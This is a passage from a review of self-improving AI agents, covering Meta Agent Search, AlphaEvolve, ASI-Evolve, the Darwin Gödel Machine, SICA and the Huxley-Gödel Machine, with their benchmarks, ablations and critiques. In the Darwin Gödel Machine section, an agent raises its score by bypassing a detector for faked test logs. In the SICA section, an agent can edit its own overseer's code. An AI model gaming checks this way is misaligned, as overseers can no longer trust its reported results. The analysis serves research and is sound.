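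Yin and colleagues also ran the agent 100 times on the mathematics test. Its score fell temporarily in 92% of runs, and in 14% it finished below its starting score. In 4% the agent stopped unexpectedly, usually because it had broken the code it needed to make further changes. A Gödel machine with correct axioms would make such an edit only if the benefit outweighed the loss of that ability. Gödel Agent instead relies on error messages and on restoring an earlier version, which works only while the code that does this still runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this risk by keeping earlier agents in an archive that its agents cannot edit.

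## Automated Design of Agentic Systems and AlphaEvolve: a fixed searcher that improves other programs

Meta Agent Search and AlphaEvolve improve other programs without changing their own search code. Meta Agent Search designs agents, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including one that Google uses to train the language models on which AlphaEvolve runs. STOP and Gödel Agent, by contrast, can rewrite the code they use to make improvements, which sometimes makes them worse at improving.

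### Meta Agent Search

People design most scaffolds by hand, deciding, for example, that a model should write out its reasoning, criticise its answer and then try again. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed giving this job to an algorithm. Most earlier attempts searched only for better prompts, so they could reword an instruction but couldn't add a second model to check the first one's answer. Hu and colleagues searched over Python code instead, which can in principle express any agent.

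In their method, Meta Agent Search, the meta agent is GPT-4 with a fixed set of instructions. The researchers gave it a framework of under 100 lines that handles basic jobs such as calling a language model, so it only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The search works as follows:

1. The archive starts with hand-designed agents and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an interesting new agent and writes its code. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
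3. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If its code fails, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

Hu and colleagues traced one search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The third design produced several answers, refined them and combined the best. Later designs tended to reuse this idea. The fifth, eleventh and twelfth designs each introduced a different kind of feedback. None of these three designs did especially well at first, but the best agent combined all three kinds of feedback.

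### Gains and transfer

On four other benchmarks, the agents designed by Meta Agent Search and seven hand-designed ones all ran on GPT-3.5. The new agents beat the best hand-designed one by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics. Their leads of 3.7 points in general knowledge and 3.0 in graduate-level science were within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold can catch mistakes in reasoning or calculation but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

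"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" also tested the three best agents from its mathematics search on other subjects, and moved the three best ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to other models.

| Transfer | Best hand-designed agent | Three transferred agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics to school word problems (GSM8K) | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 |
| Mathematics to harder word problems (GSM-Hard) | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 |
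| Mathematics to reading comprehension | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 |
| Mathematics to general knowledge | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 |
| ARC, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 23.0 | 30.0 to 37.0 |
| ARC, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Haiku | 6.3 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| ARC, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet | 39.3 | 38.7 to 48.3 |

The agents transferred well to other mathematics tests and to reading comprehension. The other results don't fully support Hu and colleagues' claim that the discovered agents consistently did better. Two of the three agents scored below the best hand-designed agent in general knowledge, and the margins of error overlap for both Claude models. The researchers also chose the three ARC agents by their scores on the test questions, so those results are probably somewhat too favourable.

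### Whether the archive helped

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the meta agent learns from its earlier designs. In one version, they showed it every earlier agent, as Hu and colleagues did. In another, they showed it only the seven hand-designed starting agents, and in a third, only the seven best agents so far. The table gives scores on held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

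| What the meta agent saw | Mathematics | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier agent | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 53.5 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta agent all its earlier designs worked worse than showing it none. Showing it only the best seven fixed this, but on new questions this was no better on average than ignoring earlier designs. El and colleagues did not test ARC, so earlier designs may really have served as stepping stones in that search. But Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a search that ignored earlier designs, so we can't tell from their account whether the archive was responsible for the improvement.

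El and colleagues also asked whether automated design was worth the money. The new agents cost more per question than the hand-designed ones, on top of the cost of the search. Measured by cost per correct answer, they paid off on only two of the four benchmarks, and only after about 15,000 questions.

Hu and colleagues pointed out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it. They left this to future work, and Hyperagents later compared a fixed meta agent with an editable one.

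### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve can work on whole codebases, whereas DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, evolved single functions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a set of language models that edit an algorithm directly and receive feedback from one or more evaluators.

A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator that scores programs. Special comments mark the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change, as Composio's *AlphaEvolve* explains. The system then repeats four steps:

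1. The prompt sampler takes a promising parent program from the program database, adds a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them.
2. An ensemble of models proposes changes. In the 2025 version, the faster Gemini Flash supplied many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplied fewer but better ones. A model can return a diff, a list of edits to particular lines, instead of a whole new program.
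3. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best working programs go into the database.

The database has to preserve some variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can do this with MAP-Elites, using features such as program length, or with "islands", which are populations that evolve separately.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The evaluator only has to check that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then add up the radii. A simple starting program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid. The last circle would have to fit in a gap between four others, so its radius would be at most 0.1 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.041, and the total would be about 2.541. AlphaEvolve found an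 arrangement with a total of 2.6359.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. Few problems are this easy to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of the system's users, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and working out what to reward. AlphaEvolve does not do this work, because its search does not change the evaluator.

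### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication matters because the method can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of blocks, then split each block the same way. Multiplying two square matrices with 4ᵏ rows then takes 48ᵏ multiplications instead of 49ᵏ, about 10% fewer for matrices with 1,024 rows. This works only if the method never swaps the order of two factors, because A × B and B × A usually differ when A and B are blocks.

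AlphaEvolve found the formula by evolving a program that searches for such formulas by gradually adjusting numbers. It started with an outline of that program. The final version needed 15 mutations, including changes to how the program chose its starting values and measured its errors. Anyone can check the resulting formula with algebra.

A month later, Dumas (2025) improved on it in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. This method also takes 48 multiplications but uses only rational coefficients, so it works for real numbers without the extra computation of complex arithmetic. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then presented a version with less numerical error. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications in the special case of binary arithmetic.

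The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Open-source systems have since caught up on some of the same problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and several systems have reached 2.6360 on the circle problem.

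### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. Its data centres run a system called Borg that decides which machine should do each job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still idle, so a better rule for placing jobs recovers wasted capacity. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Outsiders can check the matrix formula, but they can't check this figure.

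AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program for one heavily used operation, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures also imply a limit. If the kernel does 23% more work in the same time, and f is its original share of the training time, then

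f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.05.

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore shorten training by only about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the process.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Its update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system also found better cache-management rules in two days, where a comparable effort by people had taken months.

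### A loop that passes through people

AlphaEvolve is a borderline case of self-improvement. It runs on Gemini, and a faster kernel it found helped train later Gemini models, which can in turn run AlphaEvolve. Meta Agent Search does not help train the models it runs on.

But engineers chose the kernel as a target, supplied the evaluator and deployed the result, and a separate training run produced the new model. So this was not self-improvement as Ren and colleagues define it, which requires the agent to put the update into effect itself. AlphaEvolve's own prompt sampler and database rules did not change.

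A faster kernel also performs the same calculation, so it doesn't by itself make the next model more capable. It helps only if engineers use the saved time for more training or more experiments. Google's announcements report no test of whether the loop makes AlphaEvolve a better searcher, and a 1% saving would probably make too small a difference to detect.

### ASI-Evolve: searching over parts of AI development

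Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, used a similar search to look for better model architectures, training data and learning algorithms, which could affect a model's abilities more directly. Testing one architecture can take hours of training. To limit bad guesses, the system keeps a store of notes, drawn mostly from research papers, and retrieves relevant ones before writing each program. After each experiment, a language model called the analyser condenses the logs into a short report for later rounds.

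On the circle problem, the notes mainly helped the search start faster, while removing the analyser led to long plateaus. With the notes in place, a bandit method like those GPT-4 proposed in STOP reached 2.63597 in 17 rounds, while MAP-Elites took 79. Variety may matter less when a search already has good information about where to look.

The goal of the architecture search was to improve DeltaNet, a design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. In 1,773 rounds, the search produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized models, and Xu and colleagues trained five of them at a larger scale. The best averaged 52.01 on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues emphasise that this 0.97-point gain is nearly three times that of the human-designed Mamba2.

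However, eight of the 14 tests had also guided the search. The best design gained 1.52 points on those eight and only 0.25 on the six new ones. Another of the five gained 0.66 on the new tests, so some improvement carried over, but the researchers give no margins of error for these averages. They also warn that the new designs may run more slowly than ones that people have carefully optimised.

For training data, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning documents, and a language model graded samples of the results. Models trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the original data. The paper's abstract reports this 3.96-point gain. The best alternative, an existing dataset called DCLM, scored 42.42, so the lead over it was 1.71 points.

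Nearly nine-tenths of the gain over the original data comes from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on that data scored close to chance. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than from learning more facts.

The third search was for alternatives to GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Three of the new algorithms did significantly better when Xu and colleagues tried them on a larger model. The best raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 31.67%. The test has only 30 questions, so this amounts to three or four more correct answers, but the same algorithm also improved results on four other mathematics tests.

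Xu and colleagues describe their work as a closed loop for AI self-improvement, but they ran the three searches separately. They did not combine the discoveries in one model or use any of the resulting models to run the next search. People also chose the research papers and designed the evaluations. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a fixed searcher can find useful changes to several parts of AI development.

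### What Google DeepMind said in November 2026

In November 2026, several outlets reported that Gemini was improving itself, based on remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August. He discussed recursive self-improvement on the company's podcast, in an episode Moon FM (2026) dates to 19 November, and in a *Financial Times* interview at the end of the month. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with the recent jump in the abilities of Google's models. He also said that people would continue to oversee the process because of the risk of losing control.

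GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in some parts of the research, models test hypotheses, build and train experimental models, and evaluate the results. Agents control a share of the computing power reserved for Gemini, and Google expects that share to grow. This is a larger role than improving a kernel, but no automatic process yet produces the next version of Gemini.

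The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, which reported similar remarks by another member of the company in September, says the term can cover models that help researchers write code and design experiments, as well as a model that edits its own code or weights.

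Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October, found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Kavukcuoglu gave his interview about six weeks later, after the company had released Gemini 4 Neon, so the speed-up may have grown by then.

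## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) combines self-editing, as in Gödel Agent, with an archive of agents, as in Meta Agent Search. Any agent in the archive can edit a copy of its own code. The edited copy becomes a new agent, and the original stays in the archive.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent and ran 80 iterations, each producing one modified agent. The best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. The language models behind the agents stayed frozen, so the improvement came from changes to the scaffold.

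Zhang and colleagues chose coding because editing an agent is itself a coding task. They assume that an agent that improves at fixing other people's programs also improves at modifying itself. The link between task skill and self-modification was weaker in Gödel Agent, since skill at answering mathematics questions doesn't obviously help an agent rewrite its own code.

### One iteration

The starting agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites whole files. Each iteration turns an agent from the archive into a new one:

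1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It takes the log of a programming problem that the parent failed to solve and gives it to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt also contains the parent's source code, its attempted fix, the hidden tests for the problem and their results.
3. o1 lists possible improvements to the agent, chooses one and writes it up as a feature request. Its instructions ask for an improvement that would help with any codebase, not just the failed problem.
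4. The parent receives the request and edits its own code to carry it out. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, for this step. The edited code is the child.
5. The child attempts 10 programming problems, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The DGM discards all other children.

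One request was for a command that replaces an exact piece of text and makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. The parent agent wrote this command, removed the old one that overwrote whole files, and added tests for the new code. The resulting agent, number 24 in the archive, scored 40.5% and became the ancestor of many later agents.

The agent edits its own code, but another model, o1, decides what to change, following a prompt that the researchers wrote. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no basic obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself.

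Testing in stages saved money, because running an agent on 60 problems cost about $350. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, an agent attempted a further 140 problems only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

Let αᵢ be the share of problems that agent i has solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

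wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(αᵢ − α₀))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ.

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. Zhang and colleagues set its slope λ to 10 and its midpoint α₀ to 0.5. The second factor divides an agent's weight by two if it has one child and by four if it has three. The table shows this calculation for an archive of three agents.

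| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid | 1/(1 + n) | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 13% |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.25 | 0.067 | 18% |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 69% |

If the formula ignored children, A's chance would be 6% and B's would be 33%. If C had ten children and nothing else changed, its chance would fall to 28%, slightly below A's 30%. The search therefore returns after a while to agents with few children, and an agent's chance falls to zero only if it solves every problem.

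Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures only how often the search has built on an agent, not how much the agent differs from others. It also leaves out children that can no longer edit code, so repeatedly producing such children doesn't make an agent less likely to be chosen. And the formula uses the agent's own score, which may poorly predict how good its descendants will be.

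### Results and inventions

The first benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a project's code and a user's report of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check the agent's changes. The second was Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. Most of the exercises involve writing a solution in a single file. The agents solved them with o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, but still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves.

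| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, selected problems | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 exercises used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises cost about $5.

The DGM's best agent on SWE-bench did about as well as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 problems using the same Claude model. The DGM therefore started from a deliberately simple agent and achieved most of what good engineering could get out of that model. On Polyglot, its best agent did much better than Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested on that benchmark for over a year.

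The code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent added these features:

- a check that rejects an empty solution, or one that changes only test files, and makes the agent try again
- a way to view selected lines of a file
- the command that replaces an exact piece of text
- automatic summaries of earlier messages when a conversation gets too long for the model
- up to three attempts at each problem, with existing tests used to compare the solutions
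- a record of earlier attempts and their test results, which the agent sees before trying again.

All of these are sensible, but none is new to software engineering. The published changes suggest that the starting code already contained functions for running tests and for asking a model to choose between solutions. If so, the agent's contribution was to connect these functions into a working procedure.

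The best Polyglot agent gained similar features, along with commands to insert text and undo an edit. Its code also miscounts passing tests. It counts every "ok" in the test output, so a line that reads "not ok" counts as both a pass and a failure. This faulty method remained in the final version as a fallback for some languages. Selecting agents by benchmark score can remove such an error only if it lowers the score noticeably.

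### Weaker ancestors of the best agent

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both, but the DGM kept them, and further changes along the same line produced an agent that outperformed all its predecessors.

These agents may not all have been worse than their parents. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a good change can easily look like a bad one. The archive keeps agents that are worse but could lead to better ones, and it gives agents with an unlucky score another chance.

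Keeping several lines of agents also lets the search try the same idea in different ways. Agents 6 and 24 both added a way to edit part of a file. Agent 6 kept the old command and added complicated options for editing by line or by word, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 used a simpler replacement command and scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show how much the implementation matters, but the gap may partly reflect the agents' different starting points. In the published code, agent 24 inherited the ability to view selected lines, while agent 6 started from the original editing tool. The paper also seems to swap the two agents' feature requests, since each describes the other agent's code.

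### Removing the archive or the self-modification

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the DGM to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The search always edits the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The search always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

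Editing only the latest agent achieved almost nothing, because one bad change made every later change harder. This is a weak baseline, since few engineers would build on a version they knew was worse. Always editing the best-scoring agent is a fairer comparison. The full DGM beat that approach by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which is the clearest evidence that branching from weaker agents helps.

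In one version, the starting agent makes every edit, much as in Meta Agent Search. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement did not require recursive self-improvement, in which agents edit themselves. The remaining 11 points suggest that modified agents were better than the original at making further modifications.

The share of children that could still edit code points to the same conclusion. It was 51.3% in the full DGM (about 41 of 80 agents) and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit (about 26 of 80). Later agents apparently broke their own code less often. This is still indirect evidence, because the agents were editing different code instead of improving the same agent.

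Zhang and colleagues ran every version for the same number of iterations, but a run of the full DGM on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. A run that used the starting agent for all the editing, or that kept only the latest agent, cost about $10,000. The full system probably cost more because more of its agents worked well enough to reach the expensive tests. With an equal budget, the cheaper versions could have run about twice as long, although their progress had already slowed.

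### Transfer to other models and tasks

An agent could raise its score by exploiting peculiarities of one model or one set of problems. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with models and benchmarks they had not used during the search.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
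| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, close to the 30.7% of the agent that evolved there. Its scaffold also worked well with a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor when both used the original scaffold, but scored 9.5 points higher when both used the evolved one.

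The agent that evolved on Polyglot provides much weaker evidence that these improvements are general. It gained little more than one point with either Claude model, and its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench could easily be luck. Its changes may mostly have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search mainly on Python exercises and then tested the resulting agent on other languages. It did slightly better in Python than an agent from a search on all the languages, and slightly worse in the others. It still clearly outperformed both the starting agent and Aider in languages the search had not used.

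### How reliable the gains are

The main SWE-bench result and the figures for the reduced versions each come from a single run. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full DGM on Polyglot. Three runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the published run was not unusually lucky. The gaps of 8 to 10 points between the full DGM and its closest rivals on Polyglot are large compared with that variation. But the reduced versions might vary more between runs, which can't be determined from one run of each.

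Choosing the best of many agents also favours lucky ones, as the Polyglot results show. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The gain on the full benchmark was therefore about two-thirds of the gain on the search exercises. Even the 30.7% is slightly inflated, because the full benchmark includes the exercises that guided the search.

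The 50.0% on SWE-bench has no similar check, because the run held out no SWE-bench problems and the score comes from the same problems used to pick the best agent. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so luck may account for a few points of the gain but not most of it.

The diagnosis step adds another risk, because o1 has access to the hidden tests and their results. It could pass on hints about a particular problem or suggest code that contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, and memorised answers to SWE-bench would not easily explain the gain on Polyglot. Subtler tailoring to the benchmark is harder to rule out. In a side experiment on faked test logs, an agent raised its score by bypassing the detector meant to catch them.

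The frozen models limit what any change to the scaffold can achieve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite their training scripts as well, but did not try this because of the computation required. They acknowledge that newer models may need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for harder tasks.

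### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified changes

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

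Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad and checked for work outside the problem description. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests also require fixes for two others.

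Flaws like these lower the scores of the starting agent and its descendants alike, so they can't explain a rise from 20% to 50%. They matter much more for comparisons between the leading models of early 2026, which scored around 80%, because failures near that level may be due more to flaws in the test than to the model.

The audit also found contamination, which means a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some official fixes from memory. OpenAI gives one example for each model, plus another in which GPT-5.2's reasoning relied on a project's release notes. All four problems are among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used.

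OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its audit can't establish whether that model had seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data of such models. The starting agent and the best agent used the same model, so memory alone can't account for the difference between them. But some of the 30-point gain could come from better tools and repeated attempts helping the model use fixes it partly remembers. The Polyglot results are valuable here because that benchmark is less well known, though it is also public.

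The narrow selection of problems also limits the result. Of the 200 problems, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The first 60, which did most to guide the search, come only from Django and Sphinx. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that the full benchmark covers 12 projects, and now labels it "Flawed". OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on these 200 problems, so the selection was not unusually easy. But because it was narrow, a score of 50.0% on it should not be ranked with scores on all 500 problems.

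### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

A month before the DGM appeared, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described SICA, a similar coding agent that edits its own code and uses tests to evaluate the result. The main difference is that SICA always builds on the best agent so far, whereas the DGM can return to any agent in its archive.

In each round, SICA's best agent reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, then chooses an improvement and makes it. This gives it a larger role than the DGM's agent, which gets its assignment from o1. SICA also starts from a more elaborate agent, with separate sub-agents for coding and reasoning. Another language model, called the overseer, checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. The agent can also edit the overseer's code.

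SICA ranks agents by a combination of success, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

If an agent runs out of time, SICA halves this value. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825, and one that fails at the same cost and speed scores 0.325. But an agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, scores 0.5. At $2 and 150 seconds per problem, trying scores higher on average than giving up only if the agent solves more than 35% of problems. The agents did not exploit this weakness, and their average cost stayed at roughly $2 per problem.

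Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. Its score on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53%, with several large drops in between.

| Iteration | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench problems solved | 17% | 38% | 27% | 47% | 27% | 53% | 51% |

The fall at iteration 13 did not last, because the next version started from the best earlier agent. The peak of 53% is probably somewhat too high, because the same 50 problems both guided the search and measured its success, and with so few problems the standard error is about seven points.

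SICA's agents, like the DGM's, soon replaced whole-file overwriting with more precise editing tools. At iteration 9, the agent wrote a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster editing. Their limit of five minutes per problem probably lowered the starting score, so some of the gain came from finishing in time rather than solving harder problems.

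Self-editing helped much less on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The agent system averaged 76% on these tests, while o3-mini alone scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science. The main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent that used o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent had added interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

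SICA's 53% and the DGM's 50.0% are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different problems, time limits and starting agents. The version of the DGM that always edits the best scorer is a closer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to imitate SICA's approach. Its score of 39.7% suggests that branching helps, but this version lacks SICA's sub-agents, overseer and combined score for success, cost and speed.

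Robeyns and colleagues also report that SICA's early ideas strongly influenced its later ones, a problem that branching might reduce. A run that began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, tended to produce more variations on it. The archive was meant to help the agent avoid failed ideas, but every new version still descended from the current best. The DGM can return to an agent that predates the poor idea, although its formula cannot identify which agent that is.

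## Huxley-Gödel, Mendel Gödel and other successors: choosing better parents and better edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours parents with high scores and few children. This assumes that agents that solve more programming problems will have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only a weak link between an agent's score and how well its descendants do, and proposed ranking agents by their descendants' results as well as their own. Later researchers changed other parts of the search. The Mendel Gödel Machine gives agents more evidence before each edit, Group-Evolving Agents share discoveries between lineages, and Live-SWE-agent has no archive and builds tools while it works on a problem.

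### How well a score predicts descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), the conference version of the paper, compares the DGM, SICA and the new Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). After each search finished, the researchers found the best score among each agent's descendants and measured how strongly it correlated with the number the system uses to rank parents. For the DGM and SICA, that number is the agent's own score. HGM pools the test results of the agent and its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

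| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. An agent's own score carries only a little information. HGM's estimate did better in every column, although its lead over SICA on SWE-bench is small when every agent counts equally.

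HGM could have had an unfair advantage here, because its estimate for an agent includes results from the descendants it is supposed to predict. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the entire branch containing its best descendant. Still, each system's correlation seems to come from its own search, which contains different agents. Testing both kinds of prediction on the same agents would give a cleaner comparison. Agents in one lineage also often share the same best descendant, so the tables contain fewer independent cases than agents.

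### Clade metaproductivity

Biologists call a common ancestor and all its descendants a clade. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller one within it. An agent's clade is the agent and all its descendants.

Clade metaproductivity (CMP) measures how good the best member of a clade is likely to be when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over all agents a′ in the final clade of a.

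Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ can solve, and E is the average over the ways the search might go if it modifies agent a next. The value therefore depends on the agent, the search method and the remaining budget.

Nobody can know this value during the search, so HGM estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / all tests run in the clade of a.

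Suppose a starting agent has two children, A and B, and each of these has two children of its own. Each agent has attempted ten problems.

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Clade tests passed | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | starting agent | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| B | starting agent | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
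| B1 | B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| B2 | B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |

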